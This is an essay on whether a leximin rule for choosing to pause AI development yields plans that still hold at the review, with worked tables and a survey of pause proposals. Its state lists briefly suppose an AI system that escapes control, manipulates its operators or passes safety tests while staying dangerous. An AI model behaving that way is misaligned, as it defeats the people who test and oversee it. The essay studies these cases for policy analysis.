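# Does a leximin verdict to pause AI stay consistent when it is time to resume?

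## Leximin, staged decisions and what it means for a plan to hold

Leximin is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can say how likely the possible outcomes are. A person who follows it takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcomes tie, they compare the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until the options differ. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin". The comparison is lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where a later letter matters only when all the earlier letters match.

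Suppose a government with authority over AI companies uses leximin to decide whether to pause AI development. Leximin ranks pausing above continuing, so the government pauses, planning to restart in six months if safety tests find nothing alarming. The tests find nothing alarming, and after six months the government applies leximin again to choose between restarting and waiting longer. If leximin now ranks waiting above restarting, the government has used the same rule to adopt a plan and then abandon it, even though the plan had allowed for everything that happened.

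The usual method of choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and taking the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes how critics of this method in climate policy want something closer to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when uncertainty is great and the outcomes may be catastrophic. Leximin is one very strict form of such caution. It needs no probabilities, which suits a subject where experts' probabilities differ widely. But someone who maximises expected utility, and who revises probabilities in the standard way as evidence comes in, can count on the best plan at the outset remaining the best plan later, whereas a leximin user has to check that it does.

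### Comparing worst cases

A state is a way the world might be, described fully enough to determine what each option leads to, and an outcome is what an option leads to in a given state. The partition is the list of states into which someone has divided the possibilities. Maskin (1979) formalizes this in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, where Ω is an exhaustive list of states, C is the set of outcomes, and an option is a function d: Ω → C that assigns an outcome d(w) to every state w. He also notes that the same world can be described in many ways, so many different lists would work.

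Leximin grew out of a simpler rule, maximin. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, states maximin in two steps: identify the worst possible outcome of each option, then select the option whose worst outcome is best. If u(d(w)) is the score of option d's outcome in state w, with higher scores for better outcomes, maximin selects the option with the largest min u(d(w)), where the minimum is taken over all states. Leximin lists each option's scores from lowest to highest, one for each state, so a score that occurs in two states appears twice. At the first position where two options' lists differ, the option with the higher score wins.

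Here is a toy partition with three states. A realistic one would have many more.

| | A system built now would escape control | A careless rival builds first if others pause | Systems are safe and no rival is racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The scores here and in later examples are invented, and only their order matters. A score of 3 is better than 2, but not by any particular amount. Sorted from worst to best, building gives (0, 2, 4) and pausing gives (0, 3, 3). Under maximin the two tie at 0. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst scores, 2 and 3, so pausing wins. The 4 that building gives in the third state does not affect the result.

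A tie for worst outcome would be a coincidence in most everyday decisions, but it may be the normal case here. If building AI can end in catastrophe, and pausing can too (because somebody less careful carries on, or because the delay leaves some other danger unmet), then the two options have the same worst outcome and maximin cannot choose between them. Whether a pause really can end in catastrophe is a question of fact that the decision-maker has to face when listing the possible states. For somebody convinced that it cannot, maximin alone favours pausing.

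Maskin's paper also gives a reason to break such ties. If one option does at least as well as another in every state, and better in at least one, a sensible rule should never select the other. Maximin fails this condition because it treats (0, 3) and (0, 5) as equally good, while leximin meets it. Maskin also proves that leximin is the only rule that meets this condition and a handful of others, including that the labels on the states make no difference and that only the order of outcomes counts. The proof requires enough different grades of outcome.

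Because leximin uses only the order of outcomes, a tiny improvement in the second-worst outcome outweighs any improvement higher up the list, however large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Orri Stefánsson, who finds a related theory, lexicographic utility theory, hypersensitive to trivial differences in value. The complaint fits leximin at least as well, and some readers will reject the rule for this reason. The question of consistency arises for those who accept it and then have to live with a pause they started.

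### Plans and decision trees

The table treats "pause" as a single act, but another decision follows when the pause ends. Decision theorists draw such problems as trees. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* uses squares for choices and circles for points where some uncertainty resolves. The tree for a pause starts with a square, with one branch for building now and one for pausing. The pause branch leads to a circle, where the tests come out either clean or with a warning. Each result leads to another square with three branches: resume, which means restarting as the plan provides; extend, which adds another round of pause; and stop for good, which makes the pause permanent. The outcomes are at the tips of the tree.

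A plan picks one option at every decision point the decision-maker might reach, including those it never ends up reaching. With three options after each of two test results, nine plans begin with a pause, and building now is a tenth. One of the nine is "pause, resume after a clean result, extend after a warning." Pausing alone is not a plan, so an argument that leximin favours pausing is incomplete until it specifies the choice after each result, because the worst that can happen after a pause depends on what the decision-maker does when the pause ends.

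To rank plans, the decision-maker turns the tree back into a table. Fargier and Guillaume (2018), in *Sequential decision making under uncertainty*, do this by gathering every outcome a plan can reach into one list, keeping repeats. They call this step tree reduction, and it assumes that a plan is worth exactly what its list of outcomes is worth, however many stages the plan takes to reach them. Under this assumption, leximin applies to whole plans just as it applies to single options.

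### When a plan holds

A chooser is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a later point in a plan, they still prefer the choice the plan prescribes there. Bradley and Stefánsson instead define dynamic consistency by conduct, as carrying out at each point the plan made at the start. A stubborn person may meet their definition but not the first, by carrying out a plan while preferring something else. The definition by preference is the useful one here because the puzzle is about what leximin ranks first at the six-month mark, whatever the government then does.

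Changing course because of evidence is different from reversing a plan. Suppose the plan is to resume after a clean result and extend the pause after a warning. If the warning comes and the government extends, it is following its plan, even if newspapers report a change of mind. A reversal is a later choice that contradicts what the plan prescribed for the evidence received. The government commits one if it extends after a clean result, or if it gets a warning and lifts the pause before the plan's conditions are met. If the tests find something that no branch of the decision tree covers, such as a new kind of dangerous behaviour they were never meant to detect, the plan contains no instruction to contradict, and the government needs a new plan.

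Homer's Ulysses is the standard example of a reversal that someone foresees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he knows that hearing them will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The pause case is odder, because the government wants the same things throughout and applies the same rule to the same scores.

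Some rules do allow a reversal under those conditions. Fargier and Guillaume construct a case for the Hurwicz rule, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With a weight of 0.9 on the best outcome, the top plan scores 0.904 and prescribes the cautious branch at one later point. A plan that differs only in taking the bolder branch there scores 0.9. Yet when the chooser reaches that point, the same rule gives the cautious branch 0.684 and the bolder branch 0.864, even though nothing unexpected has happened. At the outset, both plans have a best outcome of 1 because each includes the same perfect score elsewhere, so only their worst outcomes affect the comparison. At the later point, that perfect score is no longer available, and the bolder branch ranks higher because its best outcome is better.

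Maximin does better. Fargier and Guillaume note that at least one of the plans it ranks first always stays consistent, but a plan tied with it for first may not. Suppose that after a warning every branch leads to 0, while after a clean result resuming scores 5 and extending scores 3. A plan to resume after a clean result has the list (0, 5), and a plan to extend has (0, 3). Maximin ties them, so the government may adopt the plan to extend, get a clean result, and then prefer to resume by the same rule. Leximin ranks (0, 5) first from the start, which removes this source of reversals. Whether it removes the others depends on separability, the condition that outcomes two plans share in some states don't affect how the plans rank.

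### What a later choice may take into account

Besides tree reduction, arguments about consistency need an assumption that Bradley and Stefánsson call consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical view that good results make an act right. It says that the choice at any moment depends only on what could still happen. At the six-month review, the government therefore drops every state that the evidence has ruled out, including disasters that could have struck but didn't, and compares resuming, extending and stopping on the states that remain. Income lost during the pause matters only if it affects future outcomes. In the toy table, if it is clear by then that no rival is racing, the middle column is removed, along with the 0 that put pausing level with building. The review then starts from a different worst case than the original decision did, so it takes an argument to show that the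 two agree.

The argument needs both assumptions. Bradley and Stefánsson describe someone who prefers one act to another if an event occurs, and also if it does not, but who prefers the other act overall. Given the two assumptions, she will not carry out her plan whether or not the event occurs. Someone who lets the past count can avoid this clash, and the economist Mark Machina has objected to the argument on these grounds. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his view that consequentialism is essentially separability in a dynamic form, so that the argument assumes what the chooser denies.

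The objection seems logically right, but a government reviewing a pause would find it hard to rely on, because ministers would have to defend the length of the pause by pointing to catastrophes that can no longer occur. Fargier and Guillaume report that many authors find it unacceptable to stick to a plan against one's present ranking, on the ground that a normal decision-maker considers only what lies ahead.

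### Why inconsistency counts as a defect

Some of the harm is waste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice his son and might turn back at the foot of the mountain. Turning back there is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Abandoning a pause halfway can likewise be worse than never starting it, because the delay has already done harm and brought little safety. Other people suffer too. Companies that accept a pause because they know the terms for lifting it, or foreign governments that match it, have no reason to cooperate if everyone can foresee that the terms will not be followed.

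Another party can also engineer losses. In the best-known example, the money pump, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. He starts with C and $100, trades three times, and ends with C and $97. Alex's preferences are circular at a single moment, which leximin's cannot be because it sorts lists into one order. To exploit a leximin user, someone would need the user's ranking at the outset to differ from the one at the review, so that they could sell the user one arrangement before the tests and a way out of it afterwards.

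According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Peter Hammond uses such cases to show that only a chooser who maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way can always follow through on the plan that looked best at the start. Taken at face value, this would rule out leximin, but the argument covers a very wide class of decision trees. Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), for instance, considers all finite decision trees, including those in which some uncertainties have known probabilities. A government that has only a ranking of outcomes over a fixed list of states faces a much narrower class, and within it leximin may do better than the general result suggests.

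*Deciding under Ignorance*, a chapter on extending the Hurwicz rule to decision trees, argues that dynamic consistency becomes counterintuitive when uncertainty comes from a lack of information, which is when people tend to use leximin. Giving up consistency may be reasonable for a private choice, but it is harder to accept for a pause that works only while others believe its terms will be kept.

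To find out whether a leximin plan still holds at its review, the decision-maker has to write down the states, outcomes and options of a pause, rank whole plans, and check whether the later choices agree with the best plan. The next questions are what causes any disagreement and whether anyone could profit from it. The practical questions are how long a pause should last, when to stop extending it, and how far an earlier plan should bind a decision-maker who now prefers something else. The AI pauses of 2026 provide real decisions on which to try these checks.

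## Writing down the states, outcomes and options of a pause

Leximin compares lists of scores. Writing those lists for a pause that ends in a second decision takes four steps. The analyst first lists the states, and then the evidence that could arrive before the second decision, noting which result each state would produce. The third step is to list the options at every point where the government has to choose. The last is to score each history, meaning everything that happens from the first decision onward, including the pause itself.

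The analysis lists the states before the evidence because a test result is informative only if it would differ between states. An analyst who starts from the results "pass" and "fail" tends to read "pass" as "safe" and leave out the state in which a dangerous system passes its tests.

### An example with four states

Suppose the government can either build advanced AI now or pause for six months while researchers work on safety. At the end of the pause, it runs tests and then either resumes or stops for good. The world is in one of four states. Under fixable danger, a system built now would escape human control, but six months is long enough to find and repair the fault. Under outside catastrophe, AI is safe whenever anyone builds it, but another disaster is coming that only advanced AI can avert, such as a pandemic worse than any before. Under hidden danger, AI would escape control even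 after the pause, and the tests miss the problem. Under visible danger, AI is just as dangerous, but the tests detect the danger.

| State | Tests after the pause | Build now | Pause, then resume | Pause, then stop for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable danger | pass | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Outside catastrophe | pass | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hidden danger | pass | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Visible danger | fail | 0 | 0 | 4 |

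A score of 0 is extinction and 10 is the best future anyone could hope for. A world that survives but never gets advanced AI scores 4. Resuming under fixable danger scores 9 because the delay makes the outcome slightly worse. Under outside catastrophe, the score is 8 with or without a pause, assuming a six-month delay still leaves time to avert the disaster.

Campaigners for a pause also worry about the outside catastrophe, though it may look contrived. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* acknowledges that if AI became permanently taboo, humanity might face other existential risks that AI could have helped it avoid. This state is the only one in which stopping for good ends in extinction. Someone who is sure that no such catastrophe exists should delete the row. Stopping for good then never scores below 4, and maximin alone is enough to choose it.

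Hidden danger and visible danger need separate rows, even though their scores are identical in all three columns, because the government can act on the difference. A plan to resume after a pass and stop after a fail ends in extinction under hidden danger and in survival under visible danger, so it would have no single score in a merged row.

Three states are still possible after a pass, but only visible danger is possible after a fail. With two options after each result, four plans begin with a pause, and building now is a fifth plan. In each state, a plan that begins with a pause gets the score of the option it prescribes after the test result that state would produce. The plan to resume after a pass and stop after a fail scores 9, 8, 0 and 4 in the four states, in the order of the table.

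### What the pause itself costs

The scores should cover what happens during the pause as well as after it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that might last decades. They expect it to forgo beneficial AI capabilities, open some paths to authoritarian control, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and burden industry and financial markets, but they still prefer it to a race. In the four-state table, drawbacks like these partly explain the gap between 9 and 10 and why stopping scores only 4. An analyst who thought the powers needed to enforce a halt might become permanent would score stopping lower.

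Other harms arise only when the pause ends. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who calculates that if hardware research continues during a pause, chips will give at least 16 times the performance for the money after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once would then allow a sudden jump in capability. PauseAI calls this a serious but arguable concern, and would also pause the relevant hardware research. The table's score of 9 suits a six-month pause, but it might need to be much lower for a twenty-year pause with no limit on hardware.

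A pause may not stop all training either. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic that training uses) but would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 with approval and monitoring. PauseAI also wants a way to approve some runs, so researchers can learn from larger systems. The score of 4 for stopping under hidden danger therefore assumes that no approved run goes wrong and that nobody builds a dangerous system in secret. A reader who doubts this could add a state in which someone builds a dangerous system despite the pause.

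Whatever scores officials use when deciding to pause, they should use the same ones at the review. If they rescore everything after six months, a change in the ranking may be due to the new scores and not to leximin.

### What real proposals put in the "resume" box

In the table, the government can always tell whether the tests have passed. Published proposals for ending a pause are seldom that clear.

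*Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier AI companies, comes closest. Each time a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses some of its work, other developers are told and pause related work, and they resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. Someone still has to set those thresholds, but after that each evaluation result leads to a definite option. The scheme is weakest in the hidden-danger row. PauseAI (2024) warns in its own proposal that relying fully on model evaluations is not enough.

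In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described the worldwide pause he would want if everyone shared his view of the risks. The pause would end when it was clear how to advance some amount further with negligible catastrophic risk, and a new pause would start before anyone went beyond that. He thought it plausible that pauses and small steps should alternate for decades. On a decision tree, resuming under this plan leads to another decision point, so the analyst can't score it until they have drawn what follows. The plan is also hard for a leximin user to apply, because "negligible risk" is a claim about probability and this chooser has declined to state any probabilities. To use the condition, they would have to replace it with something observable, such as a named set of tests, and accept that the tests might miss something.

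PauseAI sets a higher bar and would resume when building provably safe AI becomes possible. Its 2024 proposal allows the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". If the problem turns out to be unsolvable, it would never allow such training. Taken literally, this replaces the tests in the table with one that no dangerous system can pass. If every safe system passed it, the government could resume under fixable danger and outside catastrophe and stop in the other two states, for scores of 9, 8, 4 and 4, with no extinction in any state. But if nobody can produce the proof even for a system that is in fact safe, every system fails the test in every state, and the government stops for good and faces the outside catastrophe without AI. Whether the proof is attainable therefore matters a great deal for the leximin verdict. PauseAI's condition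 leaves this open, so an analyst would need separate states for the two answers. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that many people in AI development consider provably safe systems unattainable.

The Statement on Superintelligence is vaguer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published it in October 2025. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks). The prohibition is not to end unless scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement gives no way to measure either condition, so two officials looking at the same survey of scientists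 could disagree about which branch they were on. Meeting both conditions would permit an end to the prohibition without requiring one, so the box for that case still has no option in it. Scientists can also agree and be wrong, which would put a consensus in the hidden-danger row along with a misleading pass. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. These gaps are not faults in a public appeal, but they mean the statement can't serve as a plan.

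Governments have not done much better with older dangers. Finke examined eight international agreements or pairs of agreements, which covered nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. Finke found none with specific criteria for when the whole treaty should lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover countries that want to leave early.

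Finke also explains why the criteria are hard to write. A good condition should track whether the danger has fallen, and everyone should be able to see when it has been met, but these aims usually conflict. He rates progress in safety research and in society's preparedness high for accuracy and medium for verifiability, and a fixed time limit low for accuracy and high for verifiability. He adds that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy a condition regardless of its intent. In the four-state example, this would tend to turn visible danger into hidden danger, as developers learned to pass the test without removing the fault.

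He recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it. If the countries can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the limit by two years or terminate the agreement, which would end the limit rather than make it permanent. The conditions don't exist when the countries sign, so a leximin user would have to choose whether to start the pause before knowing which plans were available.

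Some proposals don't depend on safety evidence. A group of academics suggested in October 2026 that chip makers switch to chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the stop might last ten years. A date is easy to put on a tree, but it arrives in every state, so it can't separate safe systems from dangerous ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would pause AI research at once and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This condition depends on China's intentions, which none of the four rows covers, so to put it on the tree the analyst has to add states in which China will and won't make a deal.

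When a condition is vague, the analyst's best course is to pick an observable stand-in, write it down, and mark the states where it would give the wrong answer.

### Choices that change the answer

The analyst's hardest choice is how finely to divide the states. At a minimum, two states need separate rows if any option leads to different outcomes in them or if any evidence could tell them apart. At the other end, *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022), a paper on auctions, points out that leximin is clearly defined only for finitely many states, since otherwise the comparison may never finish. Between these limits nothing fixes the number of rows, and dividing one state in two can change which plan comes first, so the analyst should at least settle the list of states before seeing which plan it favours.

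Ties need as much care. The table gives 0 both to extinction caused by AI and to extinction from some other catastrophe. Suppose the analyst decides that the second is very slightly less bad and gives it a 1. The plan to stop whatever the tests show then has a worst score of 1, while every plan that resumes after a pass still has a 0 under hidden danger. Leximin compares the worst scores first, so stopping wins, and the scores of 8 and 9 for resuming are never considered. If the analyst instead gives the 1 to extinction caused by AI, stopping after a pass has the worst outcome in the table and loses. This is the hypersensitivity that Stefánsson complained of. A tie should therefore record a considered judgment that two outcomes are equally bad, not just difficulty in comparing them.

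The analyst must also decide whether to include "extend" in the decision tree from the start. The four-state table omits it for brevity, but real pauses often include the option. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arms, had a fifteen-year term that could be extended by five years by agreement, as Finke describes. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed training its next model until January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. If the analyst omits an extension that officials will consider, the winning plan will have been compared only with plans that end the pause at the first review, and officials may abandon it for an option that was left out of the comparison.

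Including the option to extend the pause makes the tree grow fast. An extension has no outcome of its own, because another choice follows it. If it leads to a second round of tests, after which the government must resume or stop, there are six ways to proceed after each of the two possible first results (resume, stop, or extend with one of four follow-up plans). That makes 36 plans beginning with a pause. Allowing a second extension raises the number to 1,444. Analysts will want to cap the number of rounds and record that choice too, especially if the worry is that a pause might never end.

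### Counting states, not branches

Sorting and comparing the scores at the tips of each plan's branches works only if every tip stands for exactly one state and every plan has a tip for every state. Trees seldom meet these conditions, because people stop drawing branches where further detail seems pointless.

Leximin can pick the wrong option when an analyst draws one option in more detail than another, even if the facts and scores are correct. An analyst might draw two tips for building now, one where AI destroys humanity and one where AI averts the outside catastrophe, which give (0, 8). The plan to pause, resume after a pass and stop after a fail has four tips, which give (0, 4, 8, 9). The worst scores tie, and building now wins on the second-worst, 8 to 4. But building now leads to extinction in three of the four states, so its correct list is (0, 0, 0, 8), and the pause wins at the second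 position, 4 to 0.

Extra branches usually lower a plan's rank. Suppose the analyst draws two tips for hidden danger on the pausing plan, one where the system escapes through a cyberattack and one where it manipulates its operators. The plan's list changes from (0, 4, 8, 9) to (0, 0, 4, 8, 9), which ranks lower even though the plan is the same. This happens because adding a score to a list sorted from worst to best can never raise the score at any position, and it often lowers one. The exception is when one list runs out before any difference appears. If the analyst draws the 9 twice and ranks the longer list higher, as "cart" follows "car" in a dictionary, the same plan ranks higher than it did before.

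Splitting hidden danger into two states is different, because it adds an entry to every plan's list. That can also change the ranking, but at least it treats all the plans alike.

The safeguard is to use the tree only to find the plans, then build a table with a row per state and a column per plan, and fill in every cell before sorting anything. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) follows a similar order for trees whose branches carry degrees of possibility, reducing each whole strategy to one equivalent lottery before comparing any two. Every plan in the four-state example then has a list of four entries, including building now, which involves no tests and only one decision.

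## Ranking the plans and checking that later choices agree

Once every plan has an entry for every state, the analyst only has to sort each plan's entries and compare the lists. The table shows this for the four-state example, with the highest-ranked plan under leximin at the top.

| Plan | Fixable danger | Outside catastrophe | Hidden danger | Visible danger | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
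| Resume after a pass, stop after a fail | 9 | 8 | 0 | 4 | (0, 4, 8, 9) |
| Stop after either result | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | (0, 4, 4, 4) |
| Resume after either result | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 8, 9) |
| Stop after a pass, resume after a fail | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | (0, 0, 4, 4) |
| Build now | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 8) |

Every plan ends in extinction in at least one state, so maximin ties all five at 0 and gives the government no reason to pause. Leximin then compares the second-worst scores, which are 4 for the top two plans and 0 for the other three. Of those two, the plan to resume after a pass and stop after a fail (the "test-led plan") ranks first because its third-worst score is 8 and the other's is 4.

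All four plans that begin with a pause rank above building now, even the one that stops when the tests go well and resumes when they go badly, because building now ends in extinction in three states and no other plan does so in more than two. With these scores, the government could decide to pause before deciding what to do afterwards. It could not do so with scores that put some of the pausing plans below building now, which might happen if a careless rival could build first during a pause.

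### The review after six months

Suppose the tests return a pass. Visible danger would have produced a fail, so the government rules out that state and compares resuming with stopping across the remaining states. Resuming gives (0, 8, 9) and stopping gives (0, 4, 4). The worst scores tie, but 8 beats 4 at the second position, so the government resumes as planned. A fail leaves only visible danger, where resuming scores 0 and stopping scores 4, so the government stops, also as planned.

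The government will see only one of these results, but the analyst should check both in advance because other parties rely on the plan before the test results come in.

At the outset, the top two plans tied at the first two positions in their sorted lists and differed at the third. After a pass, they differ at the second, because the 4 that both score under visible danger is removed. That 4 held the same position in both lists. With other scores, a shared entry could sit near the bottom of one list and near the top of the other, and it isn't obvious from the sorted lists that removing it would always leave the winner ahead.

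### Why the winner stays in front

Leximin can be applied equivalently by counting states instead of sorting scores. We count how many states give each plan the lowest score, and if the counts are equal, we move up to the next score. At the first score where the counts differ, the plan with the smaller count wins. The test-led plan and the plan to stop after either result both score 0 in one state. The counts first differ at 4, which the test-led plan scores in one state and the other plan scores in three, so the test-led plan wins.

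The counting form always agrees with the sorted form. At the first position where two sorted lists of equal length differ, one has some score b and the other has a higher score. Both lists have the same scores below b. The list with b there has more b's in total, because every score from that position on in the other list is higher than b. So b is the lowest score whose counts differ, and both forms favour the plan with fewer b's.

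Suppose two plans lead to the same outcome in some of the states. Each of those states adds one to both plans' counts for the same score, so removing the state lowers both counts by one. The gap between the two counts therefore stays the same at every score. The lowest score with a gap also stays the same, and so does the winner. This property is called separability, and the consistency of leximin plans follows from it in a few steps.

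Suppose the government adopts the plan that leximin ranks first, then gets a pass, and leximin now ranks some other option above the planned one. A new plan could take that option after a pass and otherwise match the original. The two plans have the same outcomes in every state that would have produced a fail, and the new plan ranks higher on the states that would have produced a pass. By separability, adding the fail states back cannot change that ranking, so the new plan also ranked above the original at the outset. This contradicts the assumption that the original ranked first, so leximin cannot rank another option above the planned one after a pass.

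If two options tie at the review, the whole plans containing them tied at the outset, so the government may follow either without contradicting its original ranking. The argument also holds after an extension, when a second round of tests rules out more states, because the plans compared at each review differ only in the states still possible.

The proof works only if the government keeps the same states, scores and options from the first decision to the review, since changing any of them would make the review a different problem. Each state must also produce one definite result, so the government's choice after a pass can't affect the outcome under visible danger, because that state never produces a pass.

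### A general test for rules of choice

The proof so far concerns one rule. In *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, Huntley and Troffaes (2012) look for a test that would work on any rule. They ask when the solution to a decision problem stays the same if that problem is part of any larger one. They call this property subtree perfectness, after a similar idea that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced for games.

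To test whether later choices agree with the original ranking, we pick a decision point in the tree, rank the whole plans, and note what the best ones prescribe from that point on. We then cut the tree down to the part that starts there, drop the events that can no longer happen, and solve this smaller problem by itself. The two answers must match at every decision point that some best plan reaches. The other points don't matter, since nobody who follows a best plan will have to choose there.

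Huntley and Troffaes show that a rule that passes on every tree of two small shapes passes on all finite trees, so we don't need to check every tree. In the first shape, an event has one result that leads to a choice and another that leads to something fixed. The second shape is a choice between taking one of several options now and moving on to a further choice. The four-state example contains the first shape twice. The choice comes after a pass in one case and after a fail in the other, with what happens after the other result held fixed.

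Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, give the proof and break subtree perfectness into three conditions. The conditioning property requires a rule to treat two options alike if they lead to the same outcomes in every state still possible. Leximin satisfies it because it strikes out refuted states before sorting. The intersection property amounts to a single ranking in which any two options can be compared. Leximin satisfies it because any two lists of the same length can be compared position by position. The mixture property is a form of separability, and the counting argument shows that leximin has it. Huntley and Troffaes do not discuss leximin, but their theorem covers any rule for choosing among options on a finite list of states, so leximin is subtree perfect on every finite tree that uses one fixed list.

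Many people who distrust precise probabilities do without a single ranking of their options. They use several probability distributions and accept any option that is best under at least one of them. Huntley and Troffaes describe such a chooser, who can take a sure 2 or move on. If she moves on, she can take a sure 1 or a gamble worth 3 under one distribution and −3 under the other. At the outset she would never accept the sure 1, because the sure 2 beats it. But if she moves on intending to gamble, the sure 1 becomes acceptable, because it beats the gamble under the second distribution. She may then take it and end up with 1 after turning down 2. A government whose advisers declined to rank some plans against others could make the same mistake with a pause.

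Subtree perfectness also helps when the problem changes partway through. If a new option turns up at the review, such as a partial restart, Huntley and Troffaes point out that a chooser with a subtree-perfect rule has to solve only the part of the problem that remains. The original plan may no longer be best, but the government can decide what to do without reconstructing the whole original decision.

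### Working backwards through a longer pause

A chooser with a subtree-perfect rule can also use backward induction, solving the last decisions first and working back to the start. In the four-state example, the analyst first decides what to do after a pass, where resuming wins with (0, 8, 9), and after a fail, where stopping wins with (4). Merging these gives (0, 4, 8, 9) for the test-led plan. The analyst then compares that plan with building now, so finding the best of the five plans takes three comparisons.

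The difference grows quickly. If the government can extend the pause twice, there are 1,444 plans that begin with a pause, plus the plan to build now. Finding the best by comparing them one by one takes 1,444 comparisons, while working backwards takes 21. The third-round reviews need eight (one at each of eight decision points), the second-round reviews need eight, the first-round reviews need four, and the last comparison is between the best plan that begins with a pause and building now.

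The analyst has to carry the whole sorted list of scores back at each step, not just the worst one. After a pass, resuming and stopping both have a worst score of 0, so an analyst who kept only the worst score would see no difference between them.

Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016), in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, worked out this procedure for richer trees, whose branches carry possibility degrees. These grade how plausible each event is on a scale where only the order matters. If every event is fully possible, their cautious rule reduces to leximin over the tips of the branches. They prove that the cautious rule satisfies strict monotonicity, the form of separability that backward induction needs. Strict monotonicity means that one partial plan ranks at least as high as another if and only if it still does after both gain the same continuation on the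 other branches.

The algorithm merges and re-sorts the lists wherever an event splits the tree, and keeps the best list wherever the chooser has a decision. Each list is no larger than the plan it describes, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. On randomly generated trees with up to 5,461 decision points, the algorithm took less than a second. When two plans have different numbers of branches, it pads the shorter list with perfect scores, so anyone analyzing a pause still needs exactly one tip of the tree for each state.

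A long pause with many similar reviews would make a very large tree, because the analyst would have to draw each review again for every history that could lead to it. *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to Markov decision processes, which are more compact because histories that reach the same situation share one entry.

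This shortcut fails for some rules. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* gives an example with the Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average for uncertainty not expressed as ordinary probabilities. One option scores 0.653 and another 0.650. After both are combined with the same third option, the scores are 0.653 and 0.675, so the order flips. For rules like this, finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the trees grow.

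### The equal probabilities inside leximin

Huntley and Troffaes conclude, much as Hammond does, that almost no rule except maximising expected utility is subtree perfect in general. Leximin is subtree perfect when the list of states is fixed and finite, because it then ranks plans exactly as a particular expected-utility maximiser would.

This maximiser gives every state the same probability and bases utilities on the ranks of the distinct scores in the table, counting up from 0 for the lowest. In the example, the scores 0, 4, 8 and 9 have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. With N states, an outcome whose score has rank k gets a utility of −1/(N + 1)^k. The example has four states, so N + 1 is 5 and the utilities are −1, −0.2, −0.04 and −0.008.

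| Plan | Fixable danger | Outside catastrophe | Hidden danger | Visible danger | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume after a pass, stop after a fail | −0.008 | −0.04 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.248 |
| Stop after either result | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Resume after either result | −0.008 | −0.04 | −1 | −1 | −2.048 |
| Stop after a pass, resume after a fail | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −2.4 |
| Build now | −1 | −0.04 | −1 | −1 | −3.04 |

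Expected utility is the sum divided by four, so it ranks the plans in the same order as the sum, which is also leximin's order. The two rankings agree for any table because the penalties shrink fast enough as scores rise. If one plan reaches the decisive low score in fewer states than another, its penalty at that score is smaller by at least 1/(N + 1)^k. Its penalties at all higher scores can add at most N/(N + 1)^(k+1), which is always less. So, as under leximin, no number of improvements at higher scores can make up for one more state at the decisive score.

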